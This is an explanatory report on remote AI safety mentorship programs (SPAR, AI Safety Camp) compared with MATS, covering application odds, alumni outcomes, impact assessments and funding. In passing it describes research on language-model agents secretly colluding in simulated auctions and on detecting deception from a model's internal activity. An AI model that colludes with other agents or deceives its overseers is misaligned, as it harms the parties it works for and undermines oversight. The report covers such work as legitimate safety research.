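# Remote mentorship programs for AI safety research: SPAR, AI Safety Camp and how they compare with in-person cohorts

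## How the remote programs work and whom they are for

Remote mentorship programs in AI safety let newcomers do a first research project under an experienced supervisor without moving. The projects range from technical work on keeping advanced AI systems under control to policy work on how governments and companies should handle them. In the largest program, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), a mentor supervises one or more mentees for three months. AI Safety Camp (AISC), the oldest, forms teams around projects that project leads propose. Both programs are part-time and online, and neither currently pays its participants. They are usually compared with MATS, a full-time, paid fellowship whose fellows share offices in Berkeley and London.

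### Why location matters

Training programs and employers cluster in a few cities, or hubs. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) places the Astra Fellowship in Berkeley, LASR Labs and the engineering bootcamp ARENA in London, and the ERA fellowship in Cambridge. Anthropic wrote in its autumn 2026 call for a paid residency that most of its full-time research roles require moving to San Francisco. Kairos, the nonprofit that runs SPAR, lets its staff work remotely, but it is centred in the Bay Area and pays more to those who live in a hub.

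Attending in person also changes whom a newcomer meets. Mikhail points out in *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* (2026), a guide on the forum LessWrong, that online fellows mostly talk to their own mentor and teammates. Fellows on site can talk to every mentor and fellow in the cohort, and to other researchers who work in the building.

But moving is a lot to ask. Twelve weeks in Berkeley means leaving or suspending a job, and three months away from a partner or children unless they come along. Most people from outside the United States also need a visa. (MATS sponsors the J-1, an exchange-visitor visa, for those who need one.)

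The written advice to start remotely comes largely from people in or near the training pipeline. Mikhail describes four levels: a short introductory course, skills training such as ARENA, part-time online fellowships, and full-time paid ones. He calls SPAR the "default entry point" to the third level and notes that people can do part-time fellowships alongside a full-time job. MATS advises applicants to consider joining a program like SPAR to gain research experience. This advice carries some weight because MATS sees which applications its mentors favor. The prominent endorsement of AI Safety Camp comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. In November 2025 he said that if he were to back a talent funnel, he would start there. His advice is meant more for donors than for applicants, and AI Safety Camp quotes it on a fundraising page.

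The remote programs suit scientists who have done research but written little code, and software engineers who have never run a study. Mikhail thinks a machine learning researcher who already has several publications should probably apply only to the top fellowships or directly for jobs.

### SPAR

SPAR began as a program for students, organised by groups at UC Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford. An early SPAR page describes two waves of applications, one for universities on semesters and one for those on quarters. By the summer 2024 round, a small team outside the university groups was running SPAR, and it had opened to people who were not university students. Kairos took over starting with the Spring 2025 round, as agucova (2024) announced in *Apply to be a mentor in SPAR!*.

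A round starts with mentors proposing projects. SPAR typically looks for mentors whose research experience is comparable to that of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS graduate, and for projects that fit into three months and come with a clear explanation of how they would reduce catastrophic risk. SPAR advertises the accepted projects and handles the administration. Mentors decide what to ask applicants, whom to accept, how many to take, and whether to run the project at all if nobody is suitable. Project teams can apply for up to $30,000 for computing and other research costs.

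Mentees then apply to specific projects. They fill in one general form and answer each mentor's questions, and interested mentors usually hold a short interview. SPAR takes people from undergraduates to mid-career professionals and does not require research experience; many mentees have none. For the Spring 2026 round, mentee applications ran from 17 December to 14 January, and research ran from 16 February to 16 May.

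During those three months, mentees work 5 to 20 hours a week, or roughly 65 to 260 hours in total, unpaid. Mentors put in 2 to 10 hours a week, and SPAR requires regular written reports so that projects don't stall. According to an older SPAR guide for mentees, teams are expected to meet weekly and to meet with their mentor every week or two. The round ends with Demo Day, a virtual mini-conference where teams present posters and short talks to an audience that includes researchers from established safety organisations. Many mentors and mentees choose to continue working together afterwards.

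SPAR has grown very quickly. It offered 46 projects in Spring 2025 and more than 80 in Fall 2025, when it expected to take over 200 mentees. It listed more than 130 projects for Spring 2026. In autumn 2026, Kairos reported 6,000 applications for the current round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 mentees.

Staffing has not kept pace. In January 2026, Kairos had three employees across SPAR and its other programs, and it had deliberately built programs that cost little per extra participant. So what a mentee gets out of SPAR probably depends mostly on the mentor. The Fall 2025 figures imply two or three mentees per project, so each mentee gets roughly one to four hours of a mentor's time a week, much of it shared with the team. Kairos now has twelve staff and plans to hire research managers to support newer or less experienced mentors.

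Technical projects are the largest group, though by a smaller margin than the program's name suggests. In Spring 2026, about 58 projects concerned alignment, evaluations and control (methods for keeping an AI system safe to use even if it is untrustworthy), and 18 concerned mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. About 45 were on policy and governance, 21 on security, 11 on biosecurity (new that round), 7 on the philosophy of AI and 6 on AI welfare. The categories overlap, since the counts add up to more than 160.

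### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp also builds teams around a proposed project, but the project lead can be much closer to the newcomers in experience. For the eleventh edition, which ran from January to April 2026, the camp accepted research project leads who were one year into a PhD or had completed a program such as MATS or an earlier camp. A participant in one camp could therefore lead a team in the next. More senior researchers can also lead.

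Would-be project leads send in a proposal in early autumn. The organisers comment on it, guarantee a call to everyone who applies on time, and judge the revised version. After settling the list of projects, they open applications for team members, and each lead picks their own team. Leads commit at least 10 hours a week. Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker's events listing, *AI Safety Camp 11 (AISC11)*, reports 27 public projects and a commitment of 10 hours a week for team members, or about 150 hours over the whole camp.

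AI Safety Camp's format has been fairly stable. The 2024 camp opened with a weekend of first meetings and one-on-one chats. Teams then met weekly and planned their own hours, and the camp ended with four days of final presentations. Some teams keep working together afterwards, though the organisers advise against promising that at the start.

AI Safety Camp is short of money. It had hoped to host 40 projects and more than 150 people in its eleventh edition, with stipends of $1,000 for team members and $1,500 for leads who needed them. When it called for project leads, it had no stipend funds and expected that even a late grant would cover stipends only for participants living in low-income countries. The basic budget for the twelfth edition allows each project up to $1,000 for tools and computing. A SPAR project can request thirty times that, so an applicant who wants to run large experiments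 may want to ask an AISC lead where the computing will come from.

AI Safety Camp's most distinctive feature is its range of topics. It listed technical projects, such as searching a language model's internal computations for recurring circuits, but also a YouTube channel about loss of control, a model of possible routes to a treaty pausing AI development, and organising work for Stop AI, an activist group that demands a permanent ban on superintelligence. SPAR has no category for campaigning, so a newcomer who wants to work on stopping AI development rather than studying it would fit better at the camp than at SPAR.

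Larkin's map of 4 November 2026 lists team applications for the twelfth edition as opening on 13 November and closing on 29 November. On that schedule, applications have just closed. If the camp keeps its usual calendar, the teams will start in January 2027 and the next chance to join one will come in late 2027.

### A third route, and the in-person contrast

The route to the Apart Fellowship starts with a weekend research hackathon instead of an application form. Apart Research's *About* page lists more than 8,700 participants so far in these hackathons, called Sprints, which are open to anyone, and a little over 100 researchers in the fellowship. According to Mikhail, between 5% and 20% of hackathon submissions lead to a "Studio" of four to six weeks, and about 40% of Studio participants go on to a fellowship of four to six months. A submission therefore has a 2% to 8% chance of leading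 to a fellowship, which makes this route no easier than SPAR. Its appeal is that the first step takes one weekend and leaves the participant with a small piece of finished work either way.

MATS requires far more time and provides far more support. The main program lasts 12 weeks, which at 40 hours a week comes to 480 hours, about twice SPAR's maximum. Fellows receive a stipend of $1,250 a week (about $15,000 in all), catered meals, and either housing in Berkeley or a housing stipend in London. Each also has $2,000 a week for computing and a dedicated research manager. They can apply for a further 6 to 12 months of funded research, and over 80% of those fellows get it. Length and terms vary a little by cohort. The autumn 2026 cohort lasted 10 weeks, and MATS preferred fellows to attend in person, considering remote participation only for exceptional candidates, case by case.

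MATS received 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 cohort and made 126 offers (5.7%), according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* Its scoring helps explain why people recommend doing a remote program first. In the empirical track, which drew the most applicants, research skills made up half of the composite score that decided who reached the mentors. MATS multiplied that half by 1 for experience directly relevant to the work on offer, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.6 for distant experience. A good physicist with no AI safety work could lose 40% of the research component before any mentor read the application. Completing a SPAR or AISC project is one way to recover those points.

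### Applying

SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that the most popular project of Fall 2025 drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five. High-profile mentors and well-known organisations attract the most applicants. SPAR advises applicants to look first for projects that need skills they already have, to include some less competitive ones, and to apply to many. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025), a Fall 2025 applicant, similarly suggests applying to about five projects, and not only those with famous mentors.

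SPAR publishes the share of applicants who matched with at least one project, grouped by how many projects they applied to. If every application had the same independent chance *p* of success, someone who sent *n* applications would match at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Assuming that applicants in the lowest bracket typically sent 1.5 applications, their 13% success rate implies that *p* is about 9%. The right-hand column shows the success rates that a *p* of 9% would give in the other two brackets.

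| Projects applied to | Accepted, Fall 2025 | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 13% | 13% (taking 1.5) |
| 3–5 | 20% | 31% (taking 4) |
| 6–10 | 33% | 52% (taking 8) |

The actual rates are well below the expected ones, which suggests that rejections are correlated. SPAR evaluates each application separately, but a thin coding record that puts off one mentor will probably put off the next. Applicants may also put less care into later applications or send them to projects that fit them less well. The size of the gap depends on how many projects people applied to within each bracket. It would disappear if everyone in the lowest bracket applied to two projects and everyone in the other two applied to the minimum for their bracket, but that seems unlikely.

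People who apply to eight projects may be keener or have more free time than people who apply to one, so the table doesn't show what a fifth application would add for a given applicant. Applying widely still looks worth the time. yeedrag spent eight hours on five SPAR applications, two of which had no project questions, and one more hour on interviews.

For MATS, however, *My MATS 11.0 application experience* recommends quality over quantity. The applicant who wrote it got in despite rejections from eight of nine streams (the mentor-led groups to which people apply). The two pieces of advice are compatible because a MATS application takes more work. yeedrag spent 22 hours on one, 13 of them on stream-specific questions, and got no offer.

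SPAR asks applicants to name the tools, models and papers they have worked with and, if they propose an experiment, to explain why it would work and what data it should produce. Technical applicants can prepare by working through ARENA's free online curriculum and by replicating published papers. Policy applicants need writing samples.

A rejection doesn't necessarily mean the applicant was weak, because mentors often have more strong applicants than places, and mistakes happen. One applicant, yeedrag, first received rejections from every project, then heard from two mentors who were surprised by them, and got a place after writing to Kairos.

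SPAR has probably become harder to get into since Fall 2025, when about 18% of applicants were accepted, according to yeedrag. If the 6,000 applications that Kairos reported in autumn 2026 came from 6,000 people, 500 places would mean an acceptance rate of about 8%, not far above that of MATS. "Well over 500" places would raise the rate somewhat. Kairos also says that many more of the applications are now weak, so a well-prepared applicant has better-than-average odds. But Mikhail's argument that SPAR is the easy first step relied on the Fall 2025 rates, so it makes sense for anyone applying now to have a second program in mind.

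## What the programs' own records show

### Jobs after a Kairos program

Kairos has identified about 80 people who took full-time roles at core AI safety organisations after going through its programs. The figure comes from what Kairos called a shallow retrospective, published in autumn 2026. An AI agent searched for past participants who now work full-time in AI safety, and staff checked every match by hand to confirm that the person had the job and that Kairos considers the employer mission-aligned. Kairos describes that bar as relatively high and the total as conservative. The search probably missed some people with little presence online.

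In *Head of SPAR*, a job advert, Kairos wrote that it had trained more than 1,000 people in just under two years, so the 80 are at most 8% of those trained. A later advert, *Head of Groups* (2026), puts the number at more than 1,200, which lowers the share to just under 7%. But Kairos had trained just over 600 people a year earlier, so about half of the 1,200 joined within the past year, and many of them have had little time to find a job. If all 80 came from the first 600, the rate in that group would be about 13%.

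None of these percentages is a success rate for SPAR alone, because the 80 include people from Kairos's other programs and Kairos gives no breakdown. One of those programs, Pathfinder, funds and mentors the organisers of university AI safety groups. SPAR's own rate is probably lower than the combined one, because Pathfinder's participants already care enough about AI safety to run a group. Kairos also seems to see them as stronger prospects, since it suggests that its most promising participants might be the top 30% of Pathfinder but only the top 10% of SPAR.

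Kairos thinks it deserves most of the credit for a large fraction of the 80. It points out that its programs reach people early and that many of the 80 had not taken part in any other AI safety program. It also surveys participants before and after. These are reasonable grounds for thinking Kairos helped, but they don't show what the same people would have done without it. Someone SPAR turned down could have joined one of the many other fellowships. Kairos could test this fairly easily by running the same automated search on applicants who narrowly missed a place.

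In the retrospective, Kairos also writes that it used to estimate that the strongest people it supported would take one to three years to have an impact, and that it now thinks the most promising take around five to nine months. It attributes the change mainly to a greater sense of urgency, with some people dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs to retrain. The top tenth of a SPAR round of 400 mentees would be 40 people, so the estimate is of very little use for predicting how long a typical mentee will take. It may also be partly circular, because if Kairos identifies promising people partly by how quickly they move into the field, the people it calls promising will tend to be fast.

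Those who do want research jobs face a lot of competition. In April 2026, Kairos argued in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* that the field needed program managers, operations staff and founders more than it needed researchers. It expected about 20 research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, compared with about 300 in programs for other kinds of work. Organisations told Kairos that research vacancies often drew dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often drew hundreds of applications but no more than five from people who met the core requirements.

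Kairos had a stake in this argument, since the same post launched its residency for generalists. It also declined to make a strong claim about whether generalists or researchers have more impact. But Kairos runs the largest research program, so it has little reason to exaggerate how crowded research has become. A mentee who turns out to be better at running the project than doing the experiments may have better job prospects outside research.

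### SPAR's papers and job offers

SPAR advertises that ICML and NeurIPS, two leading machine learning conferences, have accepted its research, that TIME has covered it, and that mentees have received full-time job offers as a result. It doesn't say how many offers there were, or whether the conference papers appeared in the main program or at workshops, which are usually easier to get into.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* is one SPAR project that reached ICML, in 2025. The team placed language-model agents in simulated markets where they could collude, meaning cooperate secretly at another party's expense. It tested how collusion changed with the models used, whether the agents could communicate and the pressures they faced. The project suits a part-time remote team because the experiments run entirely in simulation and divide easily among several people.

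SPAR also says that most projects lead to published papers or preprints with mentees as co-authors, but this is hard to confirm. An unofficial copy of the Kairos homepage from the Fall 2025 round lists more than 50 publications and more than 800 people supported by SPAR. That round had 309 mentees (SPAR had expected about 200) on 80 projects, or nearly four per project. If the 800 includes those 309, about 500 people had finished a round by then. At four per project, they would have worked on about 125 projects, so 50 publications would mean that very roughly 40% of projects had produced one. The share would be lower if earlier rounds had smaller teams, and therefore more projects. It would be higher if the list omits some preprints or if more papers are still on the way. SPAR's claim could be right, but a mentee may not have a paper by the end of the three months.

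The job offers are even harder to interpret. One mentee, who worked on detecting undesired behavior, got an offer for an AI safety role at Google during the program and started as it ended. The mentee said the experience had no doubt helped. It may well have, but someone who gets such an offer within three months was probably already a strong candidate.

### AI Safety Camp's alumni

AI Safety Camp publishes more detail than SPAR. When raising money for its eleventh edition, it reported that its alumni had taken 43 jobs in AI safety and founded 10 organisations, and that projects begun at the camp had received $1.4 million in grants. It listed the employers and grants individually, so readers can check what the totals include.

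The list contains 29 positions labelled as jobs, one contract, 11 internships or scholarships and at least 16 founders, so the figure of 43 probably includes most of the founders. The camp says it knows of only some of its alumni's positions, so the true number may be higher. However, the list includes a job at OpenAI. The organisers consider positions there net negative, and a donor who agrees would want to subtract it.

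The camp contributed more to some of the 10 organisations than to others. The organisers say three grew out of conversations there: AI Safety Support, AI Standards Lab and Arb Research (which later assessed the camp). For others, the list shows only that people attended a camp and later did something notable. At Apollo Research, for example, two alumni were founders and four more took jobs.

Eleven projects received grants, but three of them account for more than 80% of the money. One of the three, a project on whether advanced AI can be controlled at all, received $305,000. Its lead is Remmelt Ellen, one of the camp's organisers, so that grant is weak evidence of what the camp does for newcomers.

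The project that received the most money, $594,000, came from the eighth camp and worked on policy proposals for high-risk AI. It appears to be the origin of AI Standards Lab, which works on technical standards for the EU. In January 2025, a member of the lab guessed that without the camp they would have started full-time work in the field at least a year later, and that EU standards then nearing completion would have been much weaker. This claim is more believable than most testimonials because it is more modest. It suggests that the camp brought forward a career that would probably have happened anyway.

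A smaller project from the ninth camp seems to have changed a career more directly. A recent law graduate, new to AI governance, joined a team designing a simple way for AI developers to disclose their training data, as EU law requires for copyright purposes. The team submitted its proposal to a consultation by the EU's AI Office and received a $10,000 grant. The graduate later gave feedback on the EU's code of practice for AI developers, and by early 2025 had a job lined up at the Center for Democracy and Technology in Brussels. The tenth camp listed the graduate first on a team building a course on AI and legal liability, and the person listed first is usually the team's leader.

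The lead of a tenth-camp project on using AI to give wise advice had already taken part in the 2020 camp. They wrote that weekly meetings kept them working and a stipend eased their money worries, and they later won a place on the ERA fellowship. They also wrote that there was no way to know how much of this was due to the camp. All three accounts come from the camp's fundraising page, where people with bad experiences had little reason to post.

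The record of the tenth camp, which ran from January to April 2025, is less selective because it describes projects whether or not they went well. According to AI Safety Camp (2025), they led to papers, community resources, follow-up grants or moves into full-time work, though the organisers don't say how many led to each. The individual entries range widely:

- One team found that GPT-2 relies heavily on punctuation marks in several of its layers, while another model, Gemma, does not. It submitted a paper to the AAAI conference.
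- Another team tested whether simple classifiers could detect deception from a language model's internal activity. It submitted to a workshop within about six weeks and later won computing time for further work.
- Four participants attended weekly lectures by the researcher Abram Demski and met him individually each week. Two became co-authors on his paper.
- A team of 23 studied how models handle numerical sequences. It reported only preliminary results by the end.
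- Members of the Stop AI campaign handed out flyers in San Francisco several days a week for three months.

Demski's group got far more of a senior researcher's time than most remote participants could expect. The range of results also suggests that applicants should give more weight to the project and its lead than to the camp's overall record.

One past project lead argued that AI Safety Camp should filter projects more strictly, because newcomers can't easily tell which directions are worth pursuing. An organiser replied that every project already needed a plausible account of how it would help. The camp has since moved some way towards the project lead's position, saying in its latest appeal that it intends to examine projects' research assumptions more rigorously. The appeal included no new totals for jobs or organisations.

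### Does a remote program help with getting into MATS?

Kairos describes SPAR as the usual step before MATS, and MATS recommends programs like SPAR to applicants. The available figures on whether this route works come from MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of fellow selection dated 10 May 2026. It reads like internal working notes, so its results are best treated as provisional.

The analysis covers all the applicants for the summer 2026 cohort. Its main measure of success is whether at least one mentor-led stream ranked the applicant, which happened to about 9% of them. It tests how well various facts about applicants predict this using a statistic called AUC (area under the curve). Suppose someone picks one ranked and one unranked applicant at random. The AUC is the probability that the ranked applicant has the higher value on a given measure, with ties counting as half. A useless measure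 scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. These are the results in MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*:

| Measure | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a reference ranking of AI risks | 0.646 | 0.607–0.688 |
| Length of prior AI safety engagement | 0.597 | 0.549–0.646 |
| Number of kinds of prior AI safety engagement | 0.525 | 0.501–0.547 |

The number of kinds of engagement predicts barely better than chance, but the measure is too crude to show that SPAR is useless as preparation. Applicants ticked categories such as "structured course" and "research program", and each category counted once. Someone who had spent three months on a SPAR project would get the same score as someone who had taken a short introductory course. The measure also produces many ties, which pull the AUC towards 0.5.

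A better test would compare applicants who had done SPAR with similar applicants who had not. MATS asked applicants which programs they had attended, but a bug in the form swapped the follow-up questions, so those who ticked "research program" were asked about courses and those who ticked "structured course" were asked about research programs. The answers are reliable only for people who ticked both. The analysis doesn't report results for that group, so SPAR's own effect on admission remains unknown.

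References were more informative. MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants with a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of all other applicants. This was the largest gap for any type of reference. The next largest was for academic references in AI or machine learning, at 11.3% against 7.1%.

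Part of the gap arises because the comparison group includes 412 people with no recorded references, many of whom MATS had filtered out before they finished a full application. Without them, the group's rate rises to 8.9%, still less than half of 19.6%. But people who can get such a reference are likely to be stronger applicants in other ways.

Data from the previous cohort suggest that this explains much of it. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that fellows with a reference from a safety organisation received slightly higher ratings from their mentors, averaging 7.65 against 7.31. Once the analysis accounted for reviewers' application scores, knowing about the reference did not improve predictions of mentors' ratings. The sample was small, with 59 fellows in the second comparison, and included only people who had been admitted.

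SPAR can plausibly help with references, since many of its mentors work at safety organisations. It can also help with publications, and an applicant's publication record was the most consistent signal across cohorts in the MATS analysis. Someone choosing SPAR projects with MATS in mind should probably favor a mentor at a safety organisation who will see enough of their work to vouch for it, and a project that could realistically become a paper.

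## What outside assessments of AI Safety Camp found

The fullest outside assessment of AI Safety Camp is almost three years old and covers earlier camps. Holton and Yagudin (2024) estimated in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* that 5–10% of participants become AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field.

The camp's organisers commissioned Arb's assessment and paid $10,000 for it, and Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are camp alumni. Sam Holton, who led the work, had no connection to the camp, but the directors and the organisers could comment before publication. A day after the assessment was published, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (Remmelt and Linsefors, 2024) cited its cost figures in an appeal for donations. Remmelt Ellen, who posts as Remmelt, agreed in the discussion that readers should treat Arb's report with some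 scepticism.

### How Arb reached 5–10%

Arb surveyed participants from all the camps and got 24 replies, about 10% of everyone who had taken part. People who loved or hated a program are more likely to answer a survey about it, so Arb also looked up the careers of 101 participants in camps 4 to 6. Those camps ran online, whereas some earlier ones met in person. The intervals below cover only sampling error.

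| Measure | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First published on AI or AI safety after the camp | 21 of 101 | 20.8% | 14–30% |
| Plausibly changed course because of the camp | 8 of 101 | 7.9% | 4–15% |
| Called the camp pivotal in the survey | 4 of 24 | 16.7% | 7–36% |
| The same, if no non-respondent was converted | 4 of 249 | 1.6% | – |

The 21 people had no publications on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting their camp project and anything that grew out of it. Some would have published anyway, but Arb had no comparison group, so it couldn't tell how many. Instead, it removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight. Arb considered Fabien Roger, who went on to Redwood Research, typical of the eight.

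Whether the camp changed those eight careers was judged from public records, and the judgement could be wrong in either direction. A newcomer to research may already have been heading into AI safety, while the count would have missed an experienced machine learning researcher whom the camp persuaded to switch.

In the survey, another eight respondents said the camp had nudged them in a direction they were already going. The number who called it pivotal is four in one part of the report and five in another. One of those who called it pivotal was Leech, a director of Arb, which ran the survey. If Arb was right about the eight people it tracked, the 1.6% figure is too low, since they alone would be 3% of all participants.

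Holton and Yagudin considered 7.9% the most reasonable of these figures, and Holton put a 70% probability on the true rate being between 5% and 10%. That range is too narrow, because with a sample of 101, chance alone gives a 70% interval of about 5% to 11%. The range should also allow for mistakes about the eight careers and for changes in the camp since.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the camps differed too much in format, leadership and participants to evaluate as one program. Holton replied that this was why the tracking data, which came from three fairly similar online camps, deserved more trust than the survey. Even those three may not be typical, since Ellen regards the fourth camp, which moved online hurriedly because of COVID, as one of the two worst.

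### What a new researcher costs

Arb took the organisers' proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 a year and assumed 100 participants. If 5–10% of them became researchers, the camp would produce five to ten a year.

| Annual budget | Cost each, if 10 new researchers | Cost each, if 5 |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| $300,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

Arb's summary gives only the middle range, $12,000–30,000, calculated by pairing the small budget with the low rate and the large budget with the high one. This pairing would make sense if spending more, mostly on stipends, converted more people, but Arb had no evidence that it does. Using the 95% interval of 4–15% for the rate, instead of 5–10%, widens the full range to about $4,000–75,000.

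These figures exclude participants' time. If 100 people each worked the 150 hours that the eleventh camp asked for, they would work 15,000 hours in total, or 1,500 to 3,000 hours per new researcher. That is roughly nine to eighteen months of full-time work, unpaid in a year without stipends.

Arb Research compared the camp's cost with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI safety and other long-term risks. Grants that mentioned "upskilling" averaged $53,000 a year. Arb generously assumed that every such grant produced a researcher who would not otherwise have succeeded, and the camp still seemed to cost less or about the same.

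But the grants usually pay for a later stage. Someone who takes up AI safety because of the camp may still need a year of funded study before anyone will hire them, in which case the grant adds to the camp's cost. Adding one such grant raises Arb's middle range to $65,000–83,000. One commenter, jacquesthibs, started with the camp, went on to two rounds of MATS and then got a grant for independent research. Arb acknowledged that programs at different stages complement each other, so the claim that the camp is cheaper is hard to interpret.

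Ryan Kidd of MATS also objected to Arb's comparison between spending about $40,000 to create a researcher and spending $80,000 to fund an existing one for a year. Kidd pointed out that a funder can't support an existing researcher unless somebody has already created one, and thought that a shortage of training and mentorship limited the field more than a shortage of money did. Kidd also thought Arb should have counted the camp's role in developing people who can lead projects. Holton agreed that this would be worth studying, and said that Arb had treated effects it couldn't measure as negligible to be conservative.

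The results depend heavily on the assumed value of a new researcher. In the comments, Holton first assumed that each one would contribute ten quality-adjusted years of research, which comes to 333 years per million dollars at $30,000 per researcher. Joel Becker, another commenter, replied that the Center for AI Safety's model, which Holton was using for comparison, discounts future work by 20% a year and values a research engineer at a tenth of a scientist. Without any new information about the camp, Holton cut the estimate to about 75 years and added that a three-year delay before the person started work would halve it again.

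Arb did not try to judge the quality of research by participants or alumni, and it found no comparable conversion figure for MATS. When it asked about other benefits, 14 of 20 respondents said they had listed their camp work on later applications, and two of those 14 thought it had been crucial to getting grants or jobs. The median respondent had been in touch with five people from the camp afterwards.

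### Why some funders said no

Oliver Habryka assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund and recommended against a grant. Habryka thought well of the fund's grants to earlier camps but was unexcited by almost all the project leads and research directions proposed for what was probably the 2023 camp. By then the camp relied more on project leads, so their quality mattered more. Habryka considered funding only the promising teams but decided there were too few.

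Arb's findings are weak evidence against this objection, because the main estimate comes from camps 4 to 6, which ran before the change, and the sixth had many established mentors. The survey was also open to people from later camps, but it drew only 24 replies in all. Still, Habryka was judging plans rather than results. Linda Linsefors, then an organiser, also argued that people in AI safety disagree widely about which projects are promising. The camp accepts any project that meets a minimum standard, so any one reviewer will probably dislike most of the list. This is a fair defence of accepting varied projects, but it does little to address the concern that the standard is too low.

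Thomas Kwa made the broadest case against the camp in the discussion of Remmelt and Linsefors' appeal. Kwa put the chance that funders had a good reason to refuse at more than 30%. Kwa argued that the camp probably no longer attracted the best people because MATS had become more prestigious. Kwa added that only two of the papers the organisers listed dated from 2022 or later, and neither had appeared at a top conference. Kwa also thought Arb should have weighed alumni's later research instead of counting alumni, because a few researchers produce most of the value in a field.

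Lucius Bushnaq, a camp alumnus at Apollo Research, replied that the list contained only eight papers since 2018, so having two recent ones was little evidence of a decline. Linsefors said most of the value came from training, and that the camp was meant for people whom selective programs miss. Some participants later get into MATS, which suggests that the camp does find some of these people. Linsefors accepted Kwa's point about alumni's later research but said that assessing it would take a lot of work. Arb was due to interview the most successful alumni for a second report, which doesn't appear to have come out.

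Kwa also questioned Ellen's judgement of research, because Ellen had promoted essays arguing that advanced AI can never be controlled. Kwa and several others considered these essays badly flawed. Bushnaq agreed, but said the sixth camp had been excellent anyway. Ellen conceded that some of the essays had not been ready to share. The organisers choose projects separately, and Linsefors had accepted most of the projects in the 2024 camp, so a participant on a technical project had little reason to worry about Ellen's views.

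Peter Barnett, who attended in 2021, thought the camp was probably good on balance but worried that amateur advocacy by its campaigning projects could make people in AI safety look careless. Ellen answered that each project had a narrow scope. One, for example, would assess possible messages to Congress without sending any.

Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work at the time, also turned the camp down. The head of the team responsible later denied that the organisers' involvement in protests was a factor. Other donors had to guess why it was rejected. Austin Chen, a co-founder of the crowdfunding site Manifund, gave $1,000 to the eleventh edition but hesitated to give more, partly because it was unclear why others weren't giving. If enough donors reason this way, a lack of funding is weak evidence about the camp's quality.

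### What participants say

Bushnaq gives some of the strongest testimony. In one of the many alumni comments Ellen collected for the fundraising page *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Bushnaq says that without the sixth camp, a job in AI safety would probably have come at least a year later, and perhaps never. The project Bushnaq began there continued for two years, first on grants and then at Apollo. Bushnaq has donated €5,000 and later $5,500 to the camp, which makes the praise more credible. But Arb names Bushnaq among the survey respondents who called the camp pivotal, so this account is not fully independent of the survey.

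Bushnaq also thought that four of the six people then on Apollo's interpretability team had attended a camp. Two of Apollo's founders are alumni, so the high share may partly reflect whom they knew.

Marius Hobbhahn, one of those founders, gave a more measured assessment: the 2021–22 camp taught Hobbhahn a lot and influenced the decision to go deeper into AI safety, but MATS had more effect. Hobbhahn guessed that the camp cost about a fiftieth as much as MATS. Linsefors put the camp's cost at $600–3,000 per participant and guessed $50,000 for MATS, which would make MATS 17 to 83 times as expensive.

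Several other alumni say they got started sooner, a benefit that Arb's conversion rate doesn't measure. JJ Hepburn, who later worked with Linsefors at AI Safety Support, said the camp had brought full-time work forward by at least 18 months. However, Hepburn attended the third camp, which met in person at a hotel in Spain. Leech valued the camp mainly for its encouragement, and guessed that encouragement works 20 times better in person. Testimony from the early camps is therefore weak evidence for an online program.

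Tristan Williams, who led a project in a more recent online camp, reported that two team members had gone from being interested in AI safety to focusing on it, and at least one of them said the project was a significant reason. Another participant learned from three months of part-time work that policy research was the wrong choice. That is useful to find out, but Arb counted no benefit for participants like this.

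In an older critique on LessWrong, an independent alignment researcher had already suggested that this kind of test was the camp's main use. After interviewing a sample of participants and mentors, the researcher attributed about 35% of the camp's value to testing whether research suited people, 30% to participants showing others what they could do, and only 15% to the research itself. Participants got surprisingly little from mentors, few of whom put in many hours. Participants also tended to think they would prefer the online version, though they hadn't tried both.

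Linsefors later agreed with this picture of the camp. A 61-year-old novelist who had joined to learn and meet people replied that the camp had worked well, mostly by showing how much there still was to learn. The interviews predate the current format, in which leads work on the projects themselves, so mentoring may have improved.

Complaints are rare in all these accounts. Arb found very few, mostly about failed projects or badly organised teams, and Linsefors mentioned one participant who regretted spending the time. But people who quietly dropped out are the least likely to have commented.

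### Funding and evidence since 2024

When the organisers made their January 2024 appeal, they were running the ninth camp, which had 130 participants, without funding. For the tenth, they raised $103,000: $65,500 on Manifund, $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 in early grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Manifund appeal for the eleventh had a goal of $300,000 and raised $45,115, just above the $40,000 the organisers needed to run a basic program.

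Larger support came later in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $200,000 for the camp, $110,000 of it available only to match other donations. The entire recommendation came from the three evaluators on the fund's "Freedom Track", while the six on its Main Track recommended nothing for the camp. Of the three, Zvi Mowshowitz had publicly endorsed the camp in 2024, Nell Watson had praised it on Manifund for supporting Watson's own projects over several cohorts, and the third is anonymous. The grant shows that the camp has influential supporters, but it adds little as a new outside assessment.

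Donors were slow to use the match. AI Safety Camp had raised $20,000 towards it from three donors before the eleventh edition. When it later appealed for funding for the twelfth, $50,000 of the match remained, so donors had claimed $60,000.

The camp seems to have become more selective. It rejected 12 of 31 research proposals (39%) for its eleventh edition, up from about a fifth of comparable proposals for its ninth. This partly addresses Habryka's concern, unless the proposals got worse.

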